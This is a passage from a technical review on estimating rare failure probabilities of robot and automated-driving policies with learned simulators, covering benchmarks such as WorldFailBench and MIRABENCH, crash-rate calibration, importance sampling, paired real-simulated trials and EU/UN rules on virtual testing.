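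Testers often measure uncertainty about the input model with the *bootstrap*, in which they draw new datasets from the original one, repeat the estimate on each and see how much the results vary. With Gaussian inputs, the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true failure probability more than 90% of the time, even with 100 observations, although at that size they were extremely wide. With heavy-tailed inputs and a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵, the intervals contained the true value far too rarely until the dataset reached about ten million observations. Resampling cannot produce a shock larger than the largest in the original dataset, so every new dataset lacks the same extreme shocks.

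Fitting a generalised Pareto tail to each resampled dataset helped in most cases. But when the starting point for the tail was poorly chosen, the intervals contained the true value less often as the data grew, and eventually none did. The fitted tail had slightly the wrong shape, so more data narrowed the interval around a wrong value, just as more simulation does with the mis-scaled Gaussian.

Many learned simulators have Gaussian outputs, so the distribution at each step is light-tailed even if the recordings were heavy-tailed. Testers can check the recordings for heavy tails using the moment estimator, a statistic that Huang and colleagues recommend. In their tests with 10,000 observations, it correctly separated heavy from light tails but could not reliably rank how heavy the tails were. If the tails are heavy, Huang and colleagues advise collecting well over n/p observations of the inputs,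 where n is the number of inputs and p is the failure probability. For ten inputs and a failure probability of one in a million, that is more than ten million observations. These would form more than a million complete sums of ten inputs each, and at least one of those sums would be expected to be a real failure, so the model saves little data over waiting for failures to happen.

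## Testing whether the simulator reproduces real failures

Running more simulations cannot reduce simulator bias, so testers have to look for it by comparing simulated episodes with real ones. They usually measure the success rates of several policies in the simulator and in reality, then check whether the two sets of rates are correlated. Good results have encouraged optimism. In their survey, Mei and colleagues claim that video models can replace expensive robot trials "without compromising the reliability of evaluation results", although they also list physically impossible videos among the models' common errors. However, success rates leave out most of the information needed to study failures.

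### What agreement on success leaves out

Suppose a robot puts a cloth in a basket in 70 of 100 attempts. It drops the cloth 25 times and reaches for the wrong object 5 times. A simulator that swaps the last two numbers gives the same success rate, but it would lead engineers to work on how the robot understands the task when the real problem is its grip. The simulator could also put the failures at the wrong moment, for example by having the robot lose the cloth during the grasp, while the real robot usually loses it on the way to the basket.

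A simulator can also miss the conditions that cause failure. Suppose that on the real robot, the policy always succeeds with the basket in its usual place and always fails when the basket is 4 centimetres farther away, which happens in 1 of every 10,000 episodes. If the simulated robot succeeds in both places, p_sim is zero and p_real is 1 in 10,000. In a comparison based on 50 real episodes, the success rate would almost certainly be 100% both in simulation and in reality, so the simulator would appear to match reality perfectly.

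Testers need to check separately whether the simulator matches reality in how often policies succeed, how and when they fail, and which changes to the scene make them fail.

### Seven simulators and a rerun

*WorldFailBench*, published in October 2026, makes all three comparisons. Its main test uses RoboTwin, a hand-written simulator of two-armed robots, in place of reality. The team ran five policies on 20 tasks, with 50 episodes for each combination, and then started seven video world models from the same initial images. Each policy reacted to the generated images, so its actions could diverge from those it took in RoboTwin. Experts labelled the stage of the task at which each failure happened and whether it was a planning failure (such as choosing the wrong object) or an execution failure (such as dropping the right one).

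Two runs of the same policy from the same starting scene can end differently, even in RoboTwin. To measure this variation, the team ran all the RoboTwin episodes again and scored the second set as if a world model had produced it. An ideal simulator should score about as well as this rerun.

| Measure | Seven world models | RoboTwin rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | −0.307 to 0.597 | 0.942 |
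| Correlation of failure rates by type | −0.102 to 0.402 | 0.814 |
| Correlation of failure rates by stage | −0.123 to 0.095 | 0.903 |
| Average error in the frequency of each failure type | 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points | 6.1 points |
| Errors in failure frequency, added up over all stages | 63 to 82 points | 9 points |

The team calculated the correlation across the five policies within each task, then averaged the correlations over the tasks. The rerun's scores were high, so chance accounts for little of the gap.

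In one task, the robot has to arrange three blocks by size. In RoboTwin, one policy failed in 66% of episodes while grasping the smallest block and in 16% while placing a block. In a world model called DreamDojo, those rates were 6% and 46%. DreamDojo shifted failures from grasping to placing for all five policies, so an engineer who relied on it would have worked on the wrong part of the task each time.

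These results are weaker evidence that good agreement on success can hide poor agreement on failures, because none of the seven models agreed well on success. DW05 had the highest success correlation, 0.597, but its stage correlation was only 0.052. The next highest success correlation was 0.260. The main argument for separate tests is arithmetic like that of the cloth and the basket, with DW05 as one illustration.

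The team stopped each generated episode at 1.2 times the length of the original, so the errors might have arisen because simulated robots needed more time. To check, the team extended 3,500 failed episodes, and only 17 then succeeded.

### Where success turns into failure

To find the conditions that cause failure, the team moved, turned or resized one object in small steps and ran the policy ten times in RoboTwin at each step. They chose 60 pairs of neighbouring steps whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured each pair again with new random seeds, because a difference chosen for being large is often partly luck. Finally, they ran the same policy ten times at both steps of each pair in each world model.

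Random guessing would pick the safer of the two steps half the time. The highest world-model scores were 69% for changes in position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size, and no model was best at all three. Many models scored below 50%, partly because a predicted tie counted as wrong. The RoboTwin rerun scored between 95% and 100%. In one example, a policy's success at adjusting a bottle fell from 100% to 0% when the bottle was turned another 20 degrees. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

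In 400 of the 420 comparisons (seven models on 60 pairs), the world model understated the size of the change. It seems to smooth over sharp limits, but the result is partly due to how the team selected the pairs. They chose pairs with large changes, so even a simulator that ignored the scene would understate nearly all of them. When real success falls from 100% to 0%, as it does for the bottle, a simulator can't overstate the change. The selection of pairs doesn't explain the errors in direction as easily.

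The models could also be far too pessimistic. In LIBERO's single-arm tasks, three policies failed to grasp a can of soup in 98% to 100% of episodes simulated by DreamDojo, compared with 18% to 36% in LIBERO itself. When the team turned a book by 10 degrees, one policy's success rate fell from 100% to 70%, while three world models predicted 0% at both angles. Because the bias can go in either direction, a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

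Only one part of the study used real hardware, a humanoid robot called G1 that swept up trash and collected clothes in 400 episodes. The errors in failure-type frequency were smaller there, at 9 to 24 points. The team did not repeat the real episodes to measure chance variation. As a rough guide, two sets of 50 episodes with a true failure frequency of 25% would differ by about 7 points on average, so the two best models, at about 9 points, may have been close to the limit of what this test could detect. But even the best models were inconsistent. Across four policy versions, A2World's failure types correlated with the real ones at 0.51 for sweeping and −0.21 for clothes.

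Before the tests, the team trained these world models further on expert data for each platform. That data contains few failures, so a model trained on failures might do better.

### A model trained on failures

Tu and colleagues trained the world model they presented in October 2026 on failures, and its success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with real ones across six policies. They had no recordings of most of the failures they wanted the model to learn, so they altered the actions in successful demonstrations by opening the gripper too early, keeping it shut when it should have let go, or shifting and rotating the arm. Because nobody knew exactly what would have happened next, the model generated four videos for each altered action, and training rewarded those that followed the action and obeyed basic physics. A video scored badly if an object floated in the air, but not because the robot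 failed its task.

After this training, a simulated cup fell when the gripper opened, whereas before it had stayed suspended. Tu and colleagues also used recordings of 100 real failed attempts to measure the error between the commanded actions and the motion in generated videos. The training reduced this error from 0.376 to 0.336. The same training without altered actions reduced it only to 0.374, so training on failures seems to have made the difference.

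It is less clear how much this practice contributed to the correlation of 0.983, because Tu and colleagues do not report a correlation for the model without it. Their test was also easier in several ways than the one in *WorldFailBench*.

| | *WorldFailBench*, main test | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Hand-written simulator | Real robots |
| Policies | 5 | 6 |
| Actions | Policy reacts to the generated images | Recorded during the real episode |
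| Success rates | Compared within each task | Combined over 90 sessions |
| Agreement on kinds of failure | Measured | Not measured |
| Highest correlation of success rates | 0.597 | 0.983 |

The recorded actions probably matter most, because errors in the generated images cannot change them. They can also reveal how the real attempt went, because a robot that has dropped a cup often reaches for it again. Replaying actions also requires a real episode for every simulated one, so this kind of test does not show that the model can produce trustworthy new episodes.

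Combining tasks can also hide errors. A simulator that overrates a policy by 20 percentage points on one task and underrates it by 20 on another still gets the average right. Even so, the agreement on overall success rates is impressive. The predicted rates differed from those measured on a real robot by an average of 2.41 percentage points, or about two of the 90 sessions.

### Bad actions that turn into successes

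When training data consist mostly of successes, a world model can learn that a robot reaching for a cup ends up holding it, whatever the gripper does. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MIRABENCH*, call this *optimism bias*. They altered actions from successful episodes in six ways that should cause failure, such as gripping too weakly, letting go too early or overshooting the object. They measured how often a model's video showed the failure.

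Twelve model configurations preserved between 12.8% and 87.2% of the failures. The highest scores came from models that take instructions in words, so the prompt could describe the failure. Models that take the robot's numerical commands matter most for testing policies, and five of these six preserved less than a quarter of the failures.

Training on successful demonstrations can make a simulator worse at reproducing failures. After such training, the smaller version of DreamDojo completed 92% of ordinary tasks, up from 14%, but preserved 23.1% of failures, down from 48.7%. The larger version improved just as much on ordinary tasks but preserved 12.8% of failures before and after training. A developer who tested only ordinary tasks would not have seen that both versions preserved few failures.

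The measure probably also penalises videos that barely react to the altered action, since a model that completed only 14% of ordinary tasks could hardly have turned half of the bad actions into full successes. The published percentages match counts out of about 40 cases, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points. Yang and colleagues assume that every altered action would fail. If a weak grip would sometimes have held, the benchmark marks an accurate model as wrong.

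The effect on a failure estimate could still be large. If all of a policy's failures came from actions like these and the simulator preserved 12.8% of them, p_sim would be about one-eighth of the real failure rate.

Quevedo and colleagues found a similar bias when policies acted in unfamiliar ways. They had trained their world model, later published as WorldGym, partly on episodes from a robot policy called OpenVLA. They tested the model with OpenVLA and with versions of OpenVLA with added random noise, using LIBERO as the reference.

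| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 47% | 16% |
| Low noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| Medium noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| High noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

The world model underrated the original, familiar policy on every set of tasks, as the Veo simulator did with Google's robot policies. It overrated every noisy version. It kept the right order within each group, as Quevedo and colleagues emphasise, but got the order between the groups wrong. The original policy's simple average is 67% in LIBERO but 42% in the world model, where the low-noise version scores 50% and so appears slightly better. The uncertainty is too wide to be sure of that order, but the world model doesn't reproduce the gap of nearly 60 points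 between the two in LIBERO.

A simulator used to compare a new policy with an old one has usually trained on data from the old policy, so it may overstate the old policy's failures and miss the new one's.

### Searching for the simulator's own errors

A tester can search for such errors instead of waiting for them to turn up. BasinLens searches for starting conditions from which a world model predicts badly. Shi and colleagues used this method for the retests on fresh seeds and neighbouring scenes described earlier.

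In the block-pushing task, each candidate start has a few separate fields, such as the agent's position and the block's position. The search works as follows:

1. Run the reference environment and the world model from a few random starts, with eight seeds each, and average the four largest prediction errors for each start.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to these scores, as in Bayesian optimisation, and use it to propose promising starts anywhere in the list.
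3. Take the worst starts found so far and propose variations that replace one field with another valid value.
4. Test the most promising proposal from either source, update the model, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Replacing one field at a time keeps every start valid, which is not guaranteed when a search moves freely through a space of numbers.

With 12,016 possible starts and a budget of 64, BasinLens found at least one start above a high error threshold in 54.7% of runs. A search using only the Gaussian process did so in 40.6%, and random search in 10.9%. BasinLens clearly beat random search, but its lead over the Gaussian process search could be due to chance (p = 0.061). It also found slightly higher errors on average than the Gaussian process search, and that difference was statistically clearer. In simpler problems, with one field to vary or a short sequence of similar actions,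 standard methods did as well or better.

The retests on fresh seeds covered 24 of the 27 distinct starts that BasinLens had selected, and they show that it finds errors that recur. Shi and colleagues did not retest the starts that the other methods selected, so the retests do not show whether BasinLens's findings are more reliable than those of the other methods.

These world models predict a compressed state, which another network converts into positions, so a large position error could come from the conversion. In a test with two connected rooms, changing only the starting point raised the error in the predicted position from 13 to 89 pixels. The conversion network's own error rose only from 1.1 to 1.7 pixels, so nearly all the increase came from the world model.

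A prediction error affects p_sim only if it changes the chance of failure, so a tester could use the same procedure to look for starts where the policy fails in the simulator but not in the reference, or vice versa. Either search requires a reference that can start from any chosen condition. With 64 starts and eight seeds each, a search takes 512 reference episodes, which are easy to run in a hand-written simulator but hard to run on a robot.

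Shi and colleagues state that their lists of starts do not estimate how common such errors would be in use. Within the list, the errors were not especially rare. Random search with 64 tries per run succeeded in 10.9% of runs, which implies that roughly 1 in 550 starts lay above the threshold.

### From common failures to rare ones

All of these studies measure failures that happen often. The best real policy in *WorldFailBench* failed in 22% of its episodes. A failure with a probability of one in a million would have a 0.5% chance of appearing at least once in the 5,000 RoboTwin episodes. Tu and colleagues report an average error of 2.41 percentage points, which is small for ranking policies but about 24,000 times that probability.

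Any conclusion about such rare failures is therefore an extrapolation. Extrapolating would be reasonable if rare failures had the same causes as common ones, such as a slightly worse grip, but a policy that rarely fails has usually stopped failing in the common ways. The studies give reason for concern because the simulators tended to show false successes when actions were wrong or unfamiliar. Other simulators showed false failures instead, so the studies don't provide a correction factor.

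Part of a rare failure's probability can be tested directly. If a policy fails mainly under one unusual condition, then

p_real ≈ (probability of the condition) × (probability of failure under that condition).

Suppose a condition occurs once in a million episodes and the policy then fails 80% of the time. If the policy fails only 20% of the time under the same condition in the simulator, the simulated failure probability p_sim is four times too low, even if the simulator has the condition's frequency right. Ten staged runs of the real system would nearly always reveal the difference, because about eight would fail instead of two. So for rare failures, comparing which scene changes cause failure in the simulator and in the real system is more useful than comparing average success. This comparison still covers only the conditions someone has thought to stage, and their frequency has to come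 from other data.

### What regulators ask of virtual tests

EU rules for approving driverless vehicles already require manufacturers to justify their simulators. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. Part 4 sets out the principles and required documentation for assessing the credibility of a "virtual toolchain", meaning the software that a manufacturer uses for simulated tests. An amendment, the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), entered into force on 24 March 2026. It mainly opens the way for cars that park themselves, according to *New EU rules for automated valet parking* (2026), an article by ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology.

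The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable safety risk and keep monitoring it in service. Test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). A proposal for a parallel set of global rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation*, 2026) combines virtual tests with track and road tests, so simulation alone would not be enough to demonstrate safety.

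The term "virtual toolchain" applies however engineers built the simulator, so it can include a learned one, but it doesn't specify how to test one. A European Commission proposal to clarify the draft UN text, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026), would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests virtually, though these should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. Engineers can work out part of that scope from the equations of a hand-written simulator, but for a learned simulator they have to find it by experiment, and the results may change each time the developer retrains the model.

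Regulators are also considering virtual tests for other vehicle rules. France's report on a May 2026 workshop, *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), lists uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points that still need agreement. A safety margin for a learned simulator would have to allow for errors like those in the bottle test, where most of the models did not predict which position was safer.

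## Correcting the estimate with real incidents and real trials

Testers can use real data to correct a simulated failure estimate as well as to check it. They can use crash records to adjust how often simulated drivers crash, and real trials of the policy to measure how far simulated outcomes differ from real ones.

### Fitting simulated traffic to crash records

A traffic model trained on ordinary driving can produce far too many crashes. A prediction error of half a metre is harmless on an empty road but can make two cars overlap in a busy roundabout. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) uses crash records to correct this in a simulator called NeuralNDE.

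A neural network was trained on recordings of traffic at a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor that has one of the highest crash rates in Michigan. It uses the last two seconds of every vehicle's motion to predict a Gaussian distribution over each vehicle's next positions. Every 0.4 seconds, a conflict critic checks whether the next positions would make any vehicles collide. If so, it allows the crash with a set probability. If it doesn't allow the crash, a repair network pushes the vehicles apart. In tests, the repair network reduced the error in the crash rate by several orders of magnitude.

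Yan and colleagues choose the acceptance probability, a, by trial runs. They guess a value, measure the simulated crash rate and rescale:

new a = a × (real crash rate) / (simulated crash rate).

For example, if an acceptance probability of a = 0.5 gave 5 × 10⁻³ crashes per kilometre and the real rate was 1.21 × 10⁻⁴, the next value of a would be about 0.012. The procedure repeats this update until the simulated and real rates match, then adjusts a separately for each type of crash. If rear-end crashes made up 40% of simulated crashes but only 20% of real ones, it would halve the acceptance probability for that type.

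The final simulator had 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per kilometre, compared with 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ at the real roundabout. The close match shows that the fitting worked, but it is weak evidence that the network learned how crashes happen, because the same procedure would give the right rate to almost any simulator that crashed too often. The other statistics Yan and colleagues compared depend less on the crash fitting.

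| Statistic | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Crash rate and mix of crash types | Fitted directly to crash records |
| Speeds, distances between vehicles, yielding | Learned from recordings of the same roundabout |
| Near misses | Learned from the same recordings, with no fitting to crash records |
| Crash severity | No direct fitting, but affected by crash types and speeds |

The near-miss measures were the distances between vehicles less than 10 metres apart and *post-encroachment time*, the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it. Crash severity was calculated from the change in speed at impact and compared with five years of police reports. The simulator matched the real data closely on all three measures. Severity is the most independent test, although a simulator that produces the right crash types will already get severity partly right, since a rear-end crash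 in slow traffic is usually mild.

The conflict critic acts only one step before an impact. It therefore controls how many conflicts end in a crash but not how they develop in the preceding seconds, when an automated car would have to notice the danger and brake.

### The Driving Intelligence Test

The same University of Michigan group uses crash calibration to test driving software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Driving Intelligence Test, which estimates an automated car's crash rate in simulated city traffic. The traffic follows hand-written rules with parameters fitted to recorded driving, so this simulator is less fully learned than NeuralNDE.

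The rules describe drivers who never crash. To produce crashes, Liu and colleagues gave each simulated driver a small probability of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while. They then adjusted the probabilities of different errors until the simulated crashes matched Michigan's records. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, give the formula for this adjustment. The predicted rate of crash type k is

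R_k = A_k1·I₁ + A_k2·I₂ + …,

where A_ki is the number of crashes of type k that error i currently contributes, expressed as a rate, and I_i is the factor by which the tester changes that error's probability. An optimiser chooses factors between 0.5 and 2 that bring the predicted rates as close as possible to the recorded ones.

The formula assumes that doubling the frequency of an error doubles the crashes it causes. That assumption fails when a crash requires two errors, such as one driver missing a red light and another failing to notice the first. Doubling the probability of both errors would make the crash four times as common, but the formula predicts only twice as many. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption holds only for small changes, so they limit each factor, rerun the simulation and repeat the calculation. The reruns correct most of the formula's inaccuracy, but they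 do not establish which errors real drivers make, because different mixtures of errors can produce the same crash totals.

After calibration, simulated human drivers had 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in the Michigan records. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the simulator is realistic, but they had calibrated it on the same records, including the types and locations of crashes. They also show the simulator's traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights, but they had no real data on these, which would have allowed independent tests.

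The group tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, the university's test track. They used importance sampling. At each moment, they identified the vehicle most likely to endanger the tested car and made its dangerous manoeuvres up to 3,000 times as likely. They then weighted the results to correct for this. The estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, about 1,000 times that of human drivers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the same figure in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*.

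Crashes are common at one every 330 miles, so plain sampling would need only about 33,000 miles to estimate the rate with a relative error of 10%. For a policy as safe as a human driver, it would need about 33 million miles, so faster methods matter much more there. Sun and colleagues report that TeraSim, the simulation platform used in the test, can speed up crash-rate estimation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 by using reinforcement learning to control how often dangerous events occur. TeraSim can also close lanes or block whole roads, and the simulated traffic adapts. This helps testers find failures, but to include roadworks in a crash rate, they also need to know how often cars encounter them.

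The Autoware figure also leaves out mistakes in perception, because the software received the exact positions of all other vehicles. The group also excluded laps in which the car got stuck. The test had exposed a bug, which the developers then fixed, that left the car stuck in a roundabout after it planned a new path around another vehicle. On a real road, a car that stops there might be hit from behind, so excluding such laps could make the crash rate too low.

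Liu and colleagues also drove a real car on the Mcity track while a computer added virtual traffic around it. They saw several kinds of virtual crash, consistent with the simulation, but did not estimate a crash rate. This setup tests how the real car steers and brakes, but it cannot confirm that the traffic is realistic, because the traffic is still simulated.

### Whether human crash records apply to a new policy

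A crash rate is the product of how often dangerous conflicts arise and how often drivers in those conflicts fail to avoid a crash. Crash records determine only this product. Suppose two traffic models both reproduce the human crash rate of 3 per million miles, and a new policy fails to avoid a crash in 10% of conflicts in either model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts per million miles | 100 | 10 |
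| Share that human drivers fail to avoid | 3% | 30% |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3 | 3 |
| Share that the new policy fails to avoid | 10% | 10% |
| New policy's crashes per million miles | 10 | 1 |

The policy looks about three times as dangerous as a human driver in model A and three times as safe in model B. Records of real near misses can show which model is right even though crash records cannot, because model A produces ten times as many near misses as model B. So for testing a new policy, NeuralNDE's agreement with real data on near misses is more valuable than its agreement on the crash rate.

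When Autoware has the right of way, it does not slow down for a driver pushing into a roundabout until that driver is already in its path. Liu and colleagues saw several crashes that began this way. A human driver would often brake earlier, so many of these conflicts never appear in human crash records. If the simulator has too many pushy drivers but also makes its human drivers too good at avoiding them, the two errors cancel in the human crash rate, but the simulated crash rate for Autoware will still be wrong.

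A new policy can also create conflicts that human drivers rarely cause. In one simulated lap, Autoware stopped in an intersection on a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. Human crash records contain little evidence of how often the driver behind would hit a car that stops like this. Yan and colleagues warn that people may drive differently around automated vehicles, so their simulator may need further development.

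A more direct test would be to simulate an automated driver that has already driven many real miles and check whether the simulator predicts its real crash rate. The Michigan studies compare their simulated crash rates only with those of human drivers.

### A correction factor from chosen trials

Testing the policy itself in real trials avoids the question of whether data from human crashes apply to it. The policy would almost never fail in random trials, so the tester needs to choose trials where failure is likely and correct the estimate for that choice. Structural engineers do this with *metamodel importance sampling*, which Dubourg and colleagues use to choose runs of the true model with a surrogate.

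Their surrogate gives each input x a predicted probability of failure, π(x). Averaging π(x) over the nominal distribution p(x) gives a first estimate, p̃. They then choose inputs for the true model from the proposal distribution

h(x) = π(x)p(x)/p̃,

which favours inputs that are both common and risky according to the surrogate. The true failure probability is

p_true = p̃ · α,

where the correction factor α is the average of F(x)/π(x) over the chosen inputs, and F(x) is 1 if the true model fails and 0 if it does not. The formula works because p(x)/h(x) equals p̃/π(x), so each failure receives its usual importance weight. If the surrogate predicts a 50% risk and half of those runs fail, they contribute an average of 1 and call for no correction.

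Dubourg and colleagues tested this on a plate with eight holes and randomly varying stiffness. The surrogate's estimate was 2.85 × 10⁻⁵ and the correction factor was 0.412, so the surrogate had overstated the risk more than twofold. Multiplying the two gives about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, although their results table lists 1.41 × 10⁻⁵. A reference calculation with 25,000 runs gave 1.70 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 15%, which is compatible with the listed value but less so with the product. The corrected estimate needed only 1,250 runs.

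A tester could apply the same formula to a learned simulator by letting π(x) be the share of simulated runs of scene x that fail and replacing the true model with real trials. If every scene either always fails or never fails in the simulator, α is the share of simulated failures that also happen in reality. The correction then removes failures the simulator invented but cannot add failures it missed, because the tester never runs a real trial of a scene with π(x) = 0.

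Small predicted probabilities can also make the corrected estimate unreliable. Suppose a policy's real failure probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶. Half of it comes from scenes where the simulator correctly predicts a 50% risk, and half from scenes where it predicts a 0.1% risk but the real risk is 1%. If the tester runs 250 real trials chosen with the formula above, only about 23 will come from the scenes whose risk the simulator underestimates. There is an 80% chance that none of these 23 will fail, in which case the corrected estimate will be about 10⁻⁶, half the true value. If one does fail, it counts as 1,000 failures and raises the estimate to about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

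Dubourg and colleagues spent 1,000 of their 1,250 runs training the surrogate, and those runs did not count towards the correction factor. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, use each run both to improve the surrogate and to estimate the failure probability. They aim to reduce the number of runs needed from thousands to hundreds. They also draw some inputs from the nominal distribution, because an earlier method without such exploration could miss isolated failure regions. They prove that their method eventually explores the whole input space, but a few hundred trials would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million failure region that the surrogate misclassified as safe.

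### Pairing real and simulated trials

Another way to correct a simulator is to run the same scenes in simulation and reality, then add the average difference to the simulated result:

estimate = (average simulated result over all scenes) + (average of real − simulated over the paired scenes).

If the paired scenes are a random sample of the scenes that matter, this estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the simulator is. A better simulator only makes the estimate more precise. Statisticians call this approach *prediction-powered inference* when a model's predictions supplement a small number of real measurements.

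Suppose a policy fails in 12% of a million simulated episodes. The tester repeats 400 random scenes on the real robot. In 12 scenes only the simulated robot fails, in 4 only the real one fails, and in the other 384 the outcomes agree. The average difference is (4 − 12)/400 = −2 percentage points, so the corrected failure rate is 10%.

Each pair contributes −1, 0 or 1 to the difference. If a fraction d of pairs disagree, the variance of one contribution is at most d, and the standard error of the average over n pairs is approximately

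√(d/n).

Here d = 16/400 = 0.04, so the standard error is √(0.04/400), or 1 percentage point. The 400 real trials alone would give a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or 1.5 percentage points. Without a simulator, it would take about 900 real trials to match the paired estimate's precision.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried this with a real robot arm picking up about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. They used a physics-based simulator and suggest learned video simulators for future work. They scored partial success between 0 and 1, used 60 paired evaluations, and calculated 90% confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples.

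| Policy and test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Extra simulated evaluations | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained only on picking up a tomato, tested on many objects | 0.72 | Up to 700 | More than 25% |
| General-purpose policy π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | More than 2,100 | More than 20% |
| π₀, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | Same procedure | None |

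For the tomato policy, the width of the confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. Badithela and colleagues also ran up to 50,000 simulated evaluations for π₀ with four starting positions, reusing simulated objects. The interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000 because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 real-minus-simulated differences.

The last row is the most relevant to safe policies. The fourth position was harder than the others both in the simulator and on the real robot. Once the team removed it, the differences between the remaining positions were subtler, and the simulator no longer predicted them. Similarly, once a policy has stopped failing in obvious situations, a learned simulator may not predict the subtler differences that remain.

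To make the pairs agree, the team used the same random seed for the policy in both settings and averaged 20 simulated runs with the object placed within a two-centimetre square around its real position. But the extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones. The team removed those without a real counterpart in category or shape, but the correction still assumes that the two collections represent the same range of objects.

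*Control variates* are a closely related method in which the tester can reduce the weight given to the simulator:

estimate = (average real result) + c · (average simulated result over all scenes − average simulated result over the paired scenes).

With c = 1, this is nearly the same as adding the average difference. If the real and simulated scores vary equally, c = 1 reduces the variance only when their correlation ρ is above 0.5. The best choice of c reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² of its original value when simulation is plentiful, so a weakly correlated simulator helps little but does not increase the variance. But the tester has to estimate c and the remaining variance from a small number of pairs. In a test where one simulator stood in for reality, Badithela and colleagues found that control-variate intervals could become less reliable as they added simulations.

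### Pairs for one-in-a-million failures

Random pairs hardly help when failures are very rare. Suppose both p_real and p_sim are about 10⁻⁶, and the real and simulated outcomes disagree in one scene per million. A standard error of 10⁻⁷, or 10% of p_real, requires

n = d/(10⁻⁷)² = 10⁸ pairs.

That is as many real episodes as the tester would need without a simulator. Even if the simulator disagreed with reality in only one scene in ten million, the tester would still need ten million pairs.

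A small random sample can also make the estimate look more certain than it is. A sample of 1,000 random pairs would almost certainly contain no failure in either setting. The average difference and its estimated standard error would both be zero, so the tester would keep the simulated estimate with apparently no uncertainty about its bias. By the rule of three, 1,000 pairs without a disagreement only show that d is below about 0.003, which is 3,000 times the failure probability. A valid small-sample interval would avoid this false precision but be far too wide to be useful.

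The tester can instead choose pairs from a proposal distribution q that favours suspected failures and weight the differences:

estimate = p_sim + average of [p(x)/q(x)] · [F_real(x) − F_sim(x)].

Suppose simulation suggests that failures happen only when low sun coincides with a pedestrian stepping out late. This situation occurs in 1 of every 100,000 episodes, and the simulated policy fails in 10% of those cases, so p_sim is 10⁻⁶. The tester stages the situation 100 times with a dummy, and the real policy fails 20 times. The corrected estimate is 2 × 10⁻⁶, with a relative error of about 20%. Real-world testing on random episodes would take about 12.5 million episodes to reach the same precision.

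The staged trials provide no evidence about failures in other situations, which the simulator may have missed. Bounding the probability of those failures below one in a million would still take three million ordinary real episodes without a failure. The staged trials also don't measure how often the dangerous situation occurs, so that frequency has to come from other data.

Virtual traffic makes some aimed trials much safer. At Mcity, Liu and colleagues had a virtual car run a red light in front of a real test car, which braked but still hit the virtual one. Their platform can also add virtual cars to the camera images, so that a test includes perception as well as planning. A tester could use such trials to correct errors in how the simulator represents the tested car. Correcting how the simulator's red-light runners behave, or how often they appear, would still require data from real roads.

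### Conservative estimates

If the remaining error is hard to correct, the tester can try to make the estimate too high rather than too low. Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, argues that certification needs this kind of upper bound. Many surrogate methods come with a proof that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of runs grows without limit, but that is little help to someone who can run the true model only a few times. Bousquet also wants the bound to be reasonably tight. If the true probability is about 10⁻⁶, the bound should be well below 10⁻⁵.

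A tester can bound the failure probability by counting near failures as failures. In the Gaussian example, the policy fails when the disturbance exceeds 4.75. If the tester knows that the simulator misplaces this threshold by at most 0.25, counting every value above 4.5 as a failure gives a safe bound of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, about three times the true probability. If the error could be as large as 0.5, the bound would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is looser than Bousquet recommends.

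The largest possible error is hard to know. Some methods use a Gaussian process to find a smaller region that is very probably safe throughout, and treat everything outside it as a possible failure. Bousquet describes one such method that needed about 200 runs of the true model for an industrial problem with only two inputs, and its result still depended on choosing a suitable Gaussian process. Bounds that hold with certainty need geometric assumptions, such as the rule in Deep-PrAE that a more extreme disturbance is never safer. Bousquet concludes that adequate guarantees are still difficult to obtain from surrogates.

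A safety margin helps with slightly wrong distances or braking times in a learned simulator, but not with events that the simulator never generates, because the simulated episodes then contain no near failures to count.

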